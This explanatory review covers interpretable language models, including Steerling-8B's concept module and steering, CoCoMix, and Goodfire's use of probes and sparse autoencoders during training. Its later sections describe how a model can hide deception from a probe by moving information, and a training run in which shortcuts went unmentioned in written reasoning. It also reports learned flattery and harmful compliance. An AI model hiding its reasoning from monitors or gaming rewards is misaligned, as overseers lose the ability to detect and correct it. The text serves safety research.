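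The fourth is the independence loss, which discourages the unknown concepts from duplicating the known ones. Without it, turning down "banking" might achieve little because an unnamed copy could carry the same information. The software measures how strongly the numbers in k̂ and û rise and fall together across many tokens, and penalises any correlation. This removes only linear relationships, a limit Mahinpei and colleagues had already found in earlier bottlenecks.

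### Teacher forcing

The concept loss rewards accurate scores, but the first loss rewards any score that helps restore the masked words, including leaky ones like those of the cat-and-dog classifier.

Madsen and colleagues limited this with teacher forcing: they sometimes replaced the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels before computing the output. When the labels are used, the model gains nothing by hiding information in its scores. They replaced every prediction at the start, then reduced the rate to half by the middle of pretraining. They treated the unknown concepts similarly, replacing û with its target from the reconstruction loss.

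The labels helped the concepts in the 1.5-billion-parameter test model match their names. When the rate fell to zero during pretraining, a language model rated the match between each concept's name and the words that concept favoured at about 2.6 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.7 when the rate stayed at one half. The test model scored just as well on the usual language tests with the rate at zero.

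The protection had to end before training did, because nobody supplies correct labels when the model is in use. In the final stage before fine-tuning, the rate of supplying correct labels for known concepts fell from one half to zero, so the model learned to work with its own scores. After that, only the concept loss kept the scores matched to the concepts they were named after.

### The training run

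Guide Labs pretrained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens, mostly web pages and synthetic questions and answers based on them. The run took about 21 days on 320 Nvidia A100 chips. A second stage, called mid-training, added 150 billion tokens, for a total of 1.35 trillion.

The concept module makes up about 4% of the model's parameters. In a model with a backbone of 10 million parameters, it would make up 89%, because the list of concepts doesn't shrink with the rest of the network. Madsen and colleagues expect the share to fall below 1% in the largest models, but they also hope to reach millions of concepts, and a longer list would raise the share.

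Pretraining left the model with four weaknesses, which mid-training tried to repair:

| Weakness | Probable cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on MMLU fell by about a quarter from their peak | The average share of hidden tokens rose from 20% to 80% during training | Hide anything from very few to nearly all tokens, with equal probability |
| Known and unknown concepts began to overlap | Heavy masking, with fewer correct labels in place of predictions | A second independence loss, between the known concepts and the residual |
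| Poor mathematics and code | Only about 100 billion tokens of either | A larger share of both |
| About a third of tested concepts did not respond to steering | The model had never met a steered representation | Short training phases with steering |

The evidence for the first cause is good. Madsen and colleagues trained two copies of the pretrained model on the same 10 billion tokens with different masking. The copy with heavy masking scored 28.0% on MMLU, and the other scored 41.6%. The evidence for the cause of the overlap is weaker, because they inferred it from the overlap's timing and several settings had changed over the same period.

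For the steering phases, Guide Labs prepared about 400 million tokens with a separate concept label for each token. The software added a concept's vector to the representations at the matching positions. One extra loss rewarded the model for raising that concept's score, and another rewarded it for favouring words typical of the concept.

Mid-training also shortened the explanations by limiting each representation to 32 known and 128 unknown concepts. A reader therefore sees at most 160 contributions per token instead of tens of thousands. Finally, Guide Labs fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, using a dataset from Olmo 3 to which it had added concept labels.

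### What Guide Labs published

Guide Labs described Atlas, causal diffusion and the concept module in three posts in December 2025. It released the base model's weights on 23 February 2026 (Guide Labs, *Steerling-8B*, 2026). The base model continues text but does not follow instructions. The accompanying software can generate text, calculate the known concepts' contributions and steer the output. It runs on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. A file supplied with the weights describes each concept.

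The release is much less complete than those of Ai2 or LLM360. It left out the training code and the tool that retrieves similar training texts, according to *Steerling*, Guide Labs' documentation for the software package. Outsiders can still edit a concept and check the predicted effect, but they cannot use the package to repeat the training or test what each loss contributed. The code has an open-source licence, but Guide Labs offered the weights only for research and evaluation while it reviewed the licences of the training data.

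In March 2026, Guide Labs then released *The FineWeb Concept Atlas*, which shows web text with labels for content, document type, tone and entities. The instruction-following version of the model came out on 3 June in an invitation-only chat service, which *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presents as a research preview. The technical report with the full recipe followed eight days later.

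## Steerling-8B: what its explanations show

Steerling-8B's three local explanations, which cover prompt words, concepts and training texts, come from three different calculations. Only the one for concepts is exact.

### Words in the prompt

Instead of simply masking each word, the tool that Madsen and colleagues describe uses a related method called integrated gradients. It turns a mask into the word in small steps and adds up the slopes along the way:

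score of token i = (1/S) Σ_s (T_i − T_mask) · g_s

T_i is the vector the model looks up for the token, T_mask is the mask's vector, S is the number of steps, and g_s is the gradient of the output's logit at step s.

Suppose the software changes a mask before "bank" into "river" in five steps, and the logit of "mud" goes from 1.2 to 1.4, 2.2, 3.4, 3.7 and 3.7. The logit has stopped changing by the end, so an ordinary gradient would give "river" a score of zero. The changes along the path add up to 2.5, the same as the drop in the logit from masking "river" outright. If the software changes all the words in the prompt from masks together, a single path gives a score for every word.

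Starting from the mask is better than starting from a vector of zeros or a padding token, as other versions of the method do, because Steerling-8B was trained with masks. Only the two ends of the path are states the model was trained on, although Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path that way. In training, each position held either a mask or a word, never a vector partway between them. Masking a word and running the model again avoids these intermediate vectors.

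### Dividing up a logit

A concept's contribution to a logit is its score multiplied by the effect of its vector on that token. The software adds these contributions up over a chunk of output and ranks the concepts:

contribution of concept i = Σ_t k_it · (K_i · W_yt)

Here k_it is the concept's score at position t, K_i is its vector, and W_yt is the list of output weights for the token written there. In this invented example, the model has written "loan" with a logit of 6.1:

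| Part | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Known (named) concepts | 2.1 | 34% |
| Unknown concepts | 3.4 | 56% |
| Residual | 0.6 | 10% |
| **Total** | **6.1** | **100%** |

Concepts supply 90% of the logit, but named concepts supply only 34%. Someone told that concepts explain 90% of the output may not realise that most of that share comes from concepts without names.

The residual makes up any difference between the concepts' contribution and the total, so the exact total is not evidence for the explanation. If nobody edits anything, the finished model would give the same output without its concept module. To show that the concepts matter, we have to look at how large the parts are and what happens when someone changes them.

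Madsen and colleagues measure size with a score called concept contribution:

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

The score averages 0.876 for the base model. The formula does not separate named concepts from unnamed ones, and its use of absolute values can hide cancellation. If the known part were +5, the unknown part −5 and the residual 1, the score would be 0.91, even though the residual equals the entire logit.

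An outside test suggests that the named share can be small. Morishige (2026), in *Can You See What's Inside?*, ran the base model on the sentence "Python is a popular programming language" and found that known concepts accounted for only 7% to 18% at each token, though one short sentence is too little evidence to settle the matter. The individual concepts also varied in how well they fit. The top concept for "popular" made sense, favouring "popular" and "famous", but the top one for "Python" favoured programming terms such as "TypeInfo" and "typeName".

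Guide Labs reported in February that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is much better evidence than the sum, since the removal could have ruined the model's answers. It suggests that the known and unknown concepts together provide most of what the model needs for those tests. Measuring what the known concepts can do alone would require removing the unknown ones too.

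### Similar training texts

To find related training data, the software works in three steps:

1. It splits the output into chunks, runs each one through Steerling-8B, and averages the representations of its tokens into a single vector of 4,096 numbers.
2. A small translation network turns this into a vector of 1,024 numbers.
3. A search compares the new vector with about 11 billion stored ones, one for each chunk of training text, and returns the closest.

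The second step is necessary because the stored vectors come from another model, the annotator that labelled the training text. The search therefore doesn't meet Madsen and colleagues' own definition, which requires similarity "under the model's own encoder". If the translation works, the search finds texts that are similar according to the annotator's vectors.

Compression shrinks each stored vector from 4,096 bytes to 64, but the index still takes up 808 GB. In a test with 1,000 chunks from the index, the search returned the chunk itself among its top ten results 96.8% of the time, so compression does little harm. Because the test started from the annotator's vectors, it did not cover the translation step or measure how relevant the results are to Steerling-8B's own writing.

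Guide Labs' claims about this feature have become more modest. The February announcement said the model could trace any token to the training data that drove the output. In March, Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) described finding the documents that "shaped" an output. In the June technical report, Madsen and colleagues call the search "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account".

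The March examples show that the June description is the accurate one. For the output "Barack Obama was the 44th US president", the matches include text about Abraham Lincoln, which covers a similar subject but could not have taught the model that Obama was the 44th president. A search like this can help developers find unwanted material, such as instructions for smoke bombs, even when its wording differs from the output. But like OLMoTrace, it does not estimate how much a document influenced the output.

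### Reading a concept against the vocabulary

A concept's vector is the same in every context, so multiplying it by the output weights of every token gives a fixed list of the words whose scores it raises most. Unlike the local explanations, which depend on the text, these lists are a global explanation of the model's last step, much like the word lists of a Backpack's sense vectors.

Morishige used them to search for concepts in March, when the software had no official way to look one up by name. Concept 30793 favoured "jokes", "humor" and "satire", and concept 22657 favoured "def", "Python" and "tuples".

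A language model rated how well such lists match the concepts' names, as in the teacher-forcing test. The base model averaged 3.77 out of 5, where 4 means that most of the words fit and 3 means that many are off topic. The judge was the same Mistral model that had named the concepts, so it may have been lenient.

Madsen and colleagues say that training did not directly reward this match, which is true of pretraining, but the steering phases in mid-training rewarded the model for favouring words typical of a concept. This reward seems to have made little difference, since the average was already 3.73 before mid-training.

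A complete set of lists would still be far from a complete global explanation, because most of the concepts have no official name and the lists do not show what activates each concept.

### Turning concepts up and down

One way to intervene is to change a concept's score in the concept module. The list of contributions then gives the exact immediate change in each logit. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) uses this method to remove a concept about landlords and tenants while the model continues a complaint about a deposit. The effect on the rest of the text can't be calculated exactly this way, because a different word changes the input for every later prediction.

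The steering method in the June report works earlier in the model. It adds the concept's vector to the representation at every masked position, in every layer from a chosen one onwards:

h ← h + γ · e

Here e is the concept's vector scaled to length 1, and γ is the strength. Because some vectors affect the output more than others, the software sets γ so that the largest direct effect on any logit is the same for every concept. If the target effect is 6 and e raises any token's logit by at most 0.5, γ is 12.

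Adding vectors in this way also works in ordinary language models. The advantage in Steerling-8B is that the model already uses the vector, so nobody has to estimate it afterwards. But the added vector passes through opaque layers before it reaches the concept module, so the exact arithmetic of the concept contributions no longer predicts the result.

Suppression subtracts the vector and also lowers the logits of words that the concept favours:

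ℓ_v → ℓ_v − s · max(0, a_v)

where a_v is the vector's effect on word v and s is the strength. Suppose a concept for academic publishing raises "publisher" by 3 and lowers "problem" by 2. Simply subtracting its effect would make "problem" more likely, and the model might start writing about problems. The formula avoids this by leaving "problem" alone.

Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 random concepts. Mistral scored the text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for its quality. The harmonic mean of the two average scores is low if either one is low.

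| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Mid-trained, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but the writing was much worse. Even after mid-training, steering's combined score was no better than the score for simple prompting before mid-training. The results for the mid-trained model do not include prompting, which may have improved too.

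The special steering phases account for only part of the improvement. In a shorter test, mid-training without them raised the concept score to 1.21. Adding them raised the concept score to 1.24 and quality from 0.99 to 1.14, with almost no change on five benchmarks. So they mainly improved the model's writing while someone was steering it.

Morishige had a similar experience with a prompt about renting an apartment. The model first wrote about location and nearby schools. Raising the landlord concept's weight to 2 made it write about evictions, and weights of 3 or more made it repeat the same tokens.

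### Harder tests of control

*Alignment Without Retraining* reports that concept control reduced harmful answers from 80% to 29% on a sample of dangerous requests. One of its methods copies the pattern of concept scores from a refusal, such as "I cannot help with that", and imposes it on the model's answer. This can produce refusals, but a system that refused every request would give 0% harmful answers on the same test. A developer would also need to know how often the method blocks harmless requests and how the software decides when to use it.

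*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares concept control across several designs. Suppressing a group of related concepts in Steerling-8B brought the probability of the associated words close to zero, and injecting the group raised it to about the level of a concept bottleneck model. Of the models tested, Steerling-8B showed the sharpest contrast between suppression and injection. However, the comparison is not quite like for like, because the researchers added vectors to Steerling-8B's early layers but changed only the concept scores in the other models. It is also not fully independent, because the first author, Pietro Barbiero, gave Madsen and colleagues feedback on their report.

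Getting a model to mention a topic is also easier than getting it to answer correctly. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested several methods for correcting a model's errors, including changes to Steerling-8B's concept scores, and concluded that interpretability did not provide a practical way to correct them. The study is weak evidence about Steerling-8B in particular, because it used the base version, which had no training in following instructions, and described the 33,732 concepts as medical, although only about 8% of them are. Still, a concept such as "cardiology" mostly describes what a passage is about, and raising its score gives the model no obvious way to reach the right diagnosis.

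### Clarity

Clarity, Guide Labs' chat service, shows an Explanations panel beside the conversation. The panel first lists the most common concepts in the whole chat. Users can click on a chunk of the answer to see the concepts behind it and the most similar training texts. When the service opened in June, input attribution was still planned.

A steering button lets users search for a concept, amplify or suppress it, and compare the new answer with the old one. Plant and Guo ask about African fauna and get an answer about land animals. When they amplify "Marine Sea Life", the new answer is about fish. They acknowledge that a different prompt could often do the same.

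Plant and Guo's example of suppression starts with a description that assumes a computer scientist is a man. Suppressing "Person-Role Nouns" makes the text gender-neutral, and they conclude that users can have more confidence in the chatbot for hiring. One rewritten description is very little evidence for that conclusion. A model can avoid "he" and still rank women's applications lower, so a fair test would compare its decisions on matched applications. The concept's name is also a problem, because a user looking for the source of a gender bias would probably not think to search for "Person-Role Nouns".

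### Does interpretability improve with scale?

Madsen and colleagues argue that models built this way become easier to understand as they grow. They fitted curves to four measures in smaller models and used the curves to forecast those measures for Steerling-8B. One set of forecasts uses only total training compute, and the other uses model size and amount of data separately.

| Measure | Forecast from compute | Forecast from size and data | Actual base model | After instruction training |
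|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept detection loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap of known and unknown concepts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution (0 to 1) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between names and favoured words (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The forecasts for concept contribution and for the match with names were quite close. The result for overlap depends on the forecast used. Madsen and colleagues emphasise that the model did better than the forecast from compute, but its overlap was about two and a half times the forecast from size and data. Curves based on size and data also fitted the small diffusion models better, explaining 88% to 94% of the variation in the four measures, compared with 50% to 75% for curves based on compute.

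The curves are too uncertain to show where the improvement would stop. Under the compute-only fit, the 90% interval for the ceiling runs from 0.85 to 1 for concept contribution, and from about 3.8 to 5 for the match with names. Steerling-8B may already be near its ceiling on both measures or still far below it.

Progress on names has been slow. The 1.5-billion-parameter test model reached a rating of 3.7 after at most 30 billion tokens, and Steerling-8B reached only 3.77 after 1.35 trillion. During Steerling-8B's pretraining, the rating peaked near 4 in the first third and then fell. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models separate concepts more cleanly, while more data brings the concepts closer to human labels. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to trade cleaner separation against a closer match to human labels.

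The low detection loss is weak evidence that the model detects concepts well, because almost every concept is absent from any given chunk. Suppose a chunk has 10 of the 33,732 labels. A detector that gave every concept a probability of 10 in 33,732, regardless of the text, would have a loss of about 0.003, not much worse than Steerling-8B's 0.002. Guide Labs' February figure is more informative. The model detected known concepts with an AUC of 96.2%, where chance would give 50%.

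Clarity uses the instruction-trained version of the model, so the increase in overlap after that training could make suppressing a named concept less effective. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts differ more between a question and its answer than between neighbouring passages of ordinary text, which could make the concepts harder to predict, but they have not tested this.

### Is the cost really fixed?

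In December 2025, Ismail and colleagues described interpretability as a "fixed tax" on performance. Madsen and colleagues repeated the idea in June, writing that models with concepts improve at the same rate as ordinary ones and stay a small, constant distance behind. To test this, they trained next-token and diffusion models with and without the concept module, then fitted

L = a · C^α

where L is the lowest prediction loss for a compute budget C. A more negative α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. They also estimated the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

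| Model | α | Loss reduction from 10 times the compute | Loss at unlimited scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 13% | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 15% | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 11% | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 15% | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

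If the gap were constant, the two models in each pair would have about the same α. The intervals do not overlap in either pair, so the rates differ. The models with concepts start with a higher loss but narrow the gap. Taken literally, the fits imply that they would eventually overtake the ordinary models and finish with a loss about 0.7 lower. This is hard to believe, since the concept module mostly adds constraints.

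Madsen and colleagues reasonably suggest that the list of concepts, which is the same length in every model, hurts the smallest models most and so makes the later improvement look unusually fast. If so, the small models are a poor guide to the penalty in large ones. The results are evidence against a penalty that grows with scale, at least over the range tested, but they don't show that the penalty is constant.

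The paired comparison also covered a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude Madsen and colleagues describe. Ordinary models used 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations and those with concepts used 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰, so the two ranges overlap by only one order of magnitude, from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the largest amount in the comparison.

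The small models predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well. The forecast was 2.61 and the result was 2.72, so the model gave correct tokens probabilities about 10% lower than expected, on average. Such a forecast is useful for planning a training run, but it doesn't show how much the concepts worsen the loss, because the small models had concepts too.

### Benchmarks against other models

Madsen and colleagues compare the base model with six others of similar size, released between 2023 and early 2025. The general tests are HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, and the mathematics tests are GSM8K and MATH. The last column shows the average score of the versions trained to follow instructions on a different set of six tests.

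| Model | Training compute | Five general tests | Two maths tests | All seven | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 61.8 | 26.2 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | about 2× | 64.0 | 8.7 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 64.3 | 11.7 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 66.1 | 50.9 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 76.9 | 43.3 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 7B | about 5× | 70.4 | 35.4 | 60.4 | – |
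| LLaMA 3 8B | about 16× | 71.1 | 32.4 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

The researchers describe Steerling-8B as within about 10% of its peers on average. The six average 57.8, so this is roughly right, but it depends on including LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek. Steerling-8B beats those two overall only because of mathematics, which mid-training targeted, and it trails both on the general tests. The comparison also leaves out programming, where the base model solved 8.5% of the problems in one test and 11% in another.

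LLaDA is the closest comparison because it is also a diffusion model and used only about twice the compute. Its base model leads Steerling-8B's by 10 points, and its instruction version leads by 21. We cannot attribute the whole gap to the concepts, because Steerling-8B also had less training, different data, and a masking schedule that damaged its knowledge during pretraining. To separate these causes, someone would have to train the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without the concept module.

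## Using interpretability tools during training

Guide Labs changed its model's architecture so that the model would explain itself. Other researchers keep an ordinary transformer and use interpretability tools to guide what it learns. Most of these tools, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, are ones people otherwise apply to finished models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's representation as a few active features from a large dictionary, in which each feature has its own vector.

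### CoCoMix: predicting another model's concepts

In pretraining, a model normally learns only to predict the next token. Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, add a second task, which is to predict features from a smaller, finished model. Their method, CoCoMix, has four steps:

1. The software runs the training text through GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. A sparse autoencoder turns GPT-2's representation of each token into features, which the researchers call concepts.
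2. It estimates how much each concept matters for the next token by multiplying the concept's strength by the gradient of GPT-2's prediction loss. The concepts with the highest scores become the labels for that token.
3. Partway through its layers, the new model predicts these labels from its own representation.
4. The software compresses the strongest predictions into a single vector and inserts it into the sequence after the token's own vector. The remaining layers use both.

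Training minimises the usual −log p plus λ × concept loss, where λ sets the weight of the second task.

The researchers compared CoCoMix with ordinary training and with distillation, in which the new model learns to imitate GPT-2's next-token probabilities. The table shows average accuracy on five tests of common sense and basic science after training on 20 billion tokens.

| Parameters | Ordinary training | Distillation | CoCoMix |
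|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 42.7% | 42.8% | 42.9% |
| 386 million | 46.8% | 47.0% | 47.5% |
| 1.38 billion | 48.7% | 49.1% | 49.7% |

The gains are small but consistent, and they occur even when the new model is more than ten times the size of GPT-2. In a longer run with 200 billion tokens, the largest CoCoMix model matched ordinary training with 21.5% fewer tokens. It needed more computing per token, though, because the inserted vectors double the length of the sequence in the later layers. To check whether this extra computing explained the gains, Tack and colleagues inserted learned vectors with no concepts in them at the same places in the 69-million-parameter model. CoCoMix still did better, so the concepts seem to help.

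The evidence that CoCoMix makes a model easier to understand is much weaker. A user can read the predicted concepts and turn one up or down. When the researchers turned up a concept for website addresses, the model completed a sentence about buying tickets with "Ticketmaster.com". A concept for months and years produced garbled text about tickets in one sample. These are only examples, and the researchers do not measure how much of a prediction depends on the concepts. Each token's vector also continues through the later layers, so Gao and colleagues class CoCoMix as a hybrid with a side channel.

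### Intentional design

CoCoMix uses an interpretability tool to supply extra labels. Goodfire wants to use such tools to choose what a model learns from its data. It calls this "intentional design" and described the idea in its February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*.

The essay's example is a text in which someone does basic maths while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths but also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. To detect this in advance, the software computes the gradient at each token, which shows how training would change the model's representation there. For each feature of a sparse autoencoder, it takes the dot product of the gradient and the feature's vector, weights it by how active the feature is, and averages the results over the text.

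Suppose a representation has two numbers. The feature "arithmetic" has the vector (1, 0) and an activation of 2, and "pirate speech" has the vector (0, 1) and an activation of 1. If training would push the representation by (0.5, 0.8), the scores are 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 for arithmetic and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 for pirate speech. The developer can now see that the model would learn both, and might want to keep only one. In Goodfire's real example, the text also strengthened features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So".

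Goodfire says that deleting the 0.8 from the update, the obvious way to remove the unwanted lesson, eventually fails because the data still reward pirate speech and the model finds another way to represent it. Goodfire concludes that a method should not work against gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. It says that algorithms for selecting lessons exist and names some earlier work that inspired them, but gives no results for the pirate example. Goodfire also imagines a language model that reads each update and uses a written constitution to help decide what the other model should learn from it.

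### Using probes to reward honest corrections

Goodfire's first published experiment was less ambitious than selecting parts of a gradient. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to reduce false claims by Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each answer and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. Checking facts is slow and expensive, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro check a sample of claims with web search, and trained probes on Gemma's representations to predict Gemini's verdicts.

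In the resulting system, one probe finds factual claims in Gemma's answer and another estimates whether each is false. When a claim looks false, the software prompts Gemma to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections. The reward combines these grades with scores for clarity and relevance.

The full system reduced false claims by 58%. At that setting, it generated 32 possible responses to each suspect claim and used the probes to choose the best. The 58% has three parts:

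| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims on its own | 10 |
| Corrections inserted in the text prevent later errors | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions deal with the false claims themselves | 13 |

Without the probes, the trained model would achieve a reduction of only about 10%. Training helped the full system more, since the original model with the same monitoring and inserted corrections achieved only about 31%. The probes caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims. Of those, the model fixed 22%, retracted 36%, and handled 42% badly.

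Prasad and colleagues checked whether the trained model was gaming the reward by making fewer claims. It made 63.4 per answer, almost the same as the original's 63.6. Its scores on most other tests barely changed, although its MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Calculating the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had graded everything. However, Gemini also judged the final results, so any consistent mistake would have affected both the training and the test. The researchers audited some of its labels by hand to reduce this risk.

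### Finding out what preference data teach

In June 2026, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire came closer to the original proposal in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They studied preference data, in which each prompt has a chosen and a rejected answer. They ran Ai2's Dolci dataset, about 260,000 such pairs, through a version of Llama 3.1 8B and used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of features that were more active in the chosen answers. They then trained the model on the data and compared its behaviour with their predictions.

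The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what changed for features across the whole dataset, but 58% for features tied to particular kinds of prompt. Goodfire's announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, gives only the higher figure.

The analysis found several lessons Ai2 surely did not intend. Some chosen answers complied with dangerous requests presented as fiction, and the trained model became more likely to do the same. The model also flattered people who asked nonsensical physics questions and added links, almost always invented, to its answers on sensitive topics.

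To change what the model learns, Bhalla and colleagues start from a formula for the ideal result of preference training:

new(y) ∝ old(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Here old(y) is the probability of answer y before training, r(y) is its reward, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to where it started. If the reward partly reflects an unwanted concept, they can subtract that part:

r′(y) = r(y) − λ · s(y)

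where s(y) is the concept's score in the answer and λ is the strength of the correction. Suppose two answers start at 50% each, β is 1, and their rewards are 3 and 2. The better one rises to 73%. If its only advantage is bold text, with a score of 2, and λ is 0.5, its corrected reward is 3 − 1 = 2. Both answers stay at 50%, so the model has no reason to learn to use bold text.

This method, reward shaping, gave the best results on safety. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it was the only method that fairly consistently made models refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Other targets were harder to isolate. Reducing one kind of formatting, such as bold text, often reduced tables and emojis too. The researchers also tried to prevent four behaviours that appeared only with certain prompts, including the physics flattery and the invented links. All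 four decreased on average, but only the decrease in invented links was statistically significant.

### Preventative steering

Another way to stop a model from learning a trait, such as flattery, is to supply the trait artificially during training. The method uses a persona vector, the average difference between a model's representations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that adding this vector during fine-tuning lets the model fit the data without shifting in that direction itself.

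Suppose a model's usual level of flattery is 1, and it would need a level of 5 to reproduce the training answers. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to supply the missing 4. If the software instead adds 4 along the flattery vector during training, the weights do not have to change to supply it, and the model can still learn whatever else the answers contain. After training, the software stops adding the vector and the level returns to 1.

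Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and Bhalla and colleagues tested a similar method on traits they had planted by rewriting 5% of the training data. These traits included overconfidence and a tendency to bring up goblins. After training on the goblin data, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on one set of prompts. Steering during training substantially reduced the planted traits, as did reward shaping and explicitly requesting the trait in the training prompts.

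Steering was less successful when the aim was to strengthen a behaviour. To make a model refuse harmful requests more often, Bhalla and colleagues steered it away from refusal while it learned from the chosen answers, so that its weights would have to compensate. But many of those answers trained it to comply. Afterwards, the refusal vector had less effect on the model, and recalculating the vector from the trained model only partly restored its effect. They suspect that the model learned to bypass the intervention. Steering towards refusal on the rejected answers worked better, perhaps because it no longer opposed what the model was learning from the data.

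### Why training against a tool can ruin it

The weakened refusal vector illustrates, on a small scale, a general objection to using interpretability tools in training, which people on some AI forums call "The Most Forbidden Technique". A 2026 forum post about Guide Labs' announcement of Steerling-8B raised the objection because one of the model's losses ties its concepts to labels. The author worried that the model could look interpretable even if its concepts had no effect on its decisions. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, another forum post, made a similar case against intentional design.

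Suppose a probe detects deception by reading the first of two numbers in a representation, and training penalises high readings. A deceptive model has the representation (3, 0), so the probe reads 3. Training could lower the reading by making the model honest. It could also move the same information to the second number, giving (0, 3), and change the later weights to read it from there. The model's outputs would stay the same, but the probe would now read 0. If deception helps the model earn rewards, training favours moving the information, because this avoids the penalty without losing those rewards.

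The developer would then be worse off than before, because a reading of 0 used to be evidence of honesty but could now come from either an honest model or one whose deception is hidden. Ordinary performance tests could not tell the two apart either. The danger is greatest for the behaviours people most want to detect, because a model that gains from them is under the most pressure to hide them.

Good evidence of this effect comes from written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of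 why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A model can leave out words more easily than a representation it needs for its calculation, so we cannot infer from this result how quickly a probe would fail.

A student project suggests that even a very accurate probe can be a bad training target. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model to solve arithmetic puzzles. A simple probe could identify the model's correct solutions almost perfectly, but when they added the probe to the reward, the model's performance collapsed.

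Training for readability more generally can fail in a similar way. The essay *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* gives the example of a neuron that responds to only one kind of token. This neuron would meet a sparsity requirement, but a person still couldn't interpret it if that "kind" were an arbitrary set of tokens.

### When the concepts carry the prediction

A probe is not part of the model's calculation, so the model can move information away from it without making its predictions worse. In a strict concept bottleneck, the information can't bypass the concepts because the prediction is computed only from them. This is a good reply to the forum post's specific worry about Steerling-8B. Removing one of that model's concepts changes the logits by a known amount, so the concepts do affect its decisions.

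The reply does not settle whether the concepts match their names, because concept scores can still leak other information, as in the cat-and-dog classifier. Steerling-8B and CB-LLM also have unnamed parts that can let information bypass the named concepts, although people can at least measure or remove those parts.

This reply is weaker for CoCoMix, because both its concept vectors and the ordinary token vectors lie on the path to the output. A model could keep the concept loss low by predicting GPT-2's concepts correctly, yet compute most of its output without using them. The reply does not apply to the probes in Goodfire's first experiment, because they are not part of Gemma's calculation.

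### When training does not push against the detector

The hidden-deception example depends on training being able to change the representations a probe reads. Prasad and colleagues prevented this by running their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model in training could increase its reward only by changing what it wrote, not by changing its internal representations.

The model could still have learned to write false corrections that passed the probes. Gemini's checks suggest this did not happen on a large scale. The probes also worked about as well on the trained model's representations as on the original's, which is encouraging for using them as monitors later. But the experiment covered only one behaviour and 360 training steps, and Prasad and colleagues say further training could change the result.

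Google's penalty and Goodfire's method both acted only on words, but Google's hid the problem while Goodfire's seems to have reduced it. One likely reason is that a correction is itself the behaviour Goodfire wanted to improve. Google's penalty applied to what the model wrote about its shortcuts, so the model could change the description and keep taking the shortcuts.

Removing bad training examples offers more protection, because the detector's score never becomes part of the reward. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* used probes to find the examples that had taught OLMo 2 7B to comply with certain harmful requests, and retraining without them significantly reduced the behaviour. However, a developer who kept filtering and retraining until a probe gave a good reading would still be selecting models for their probe score, though much more slowly than gradient descent does.

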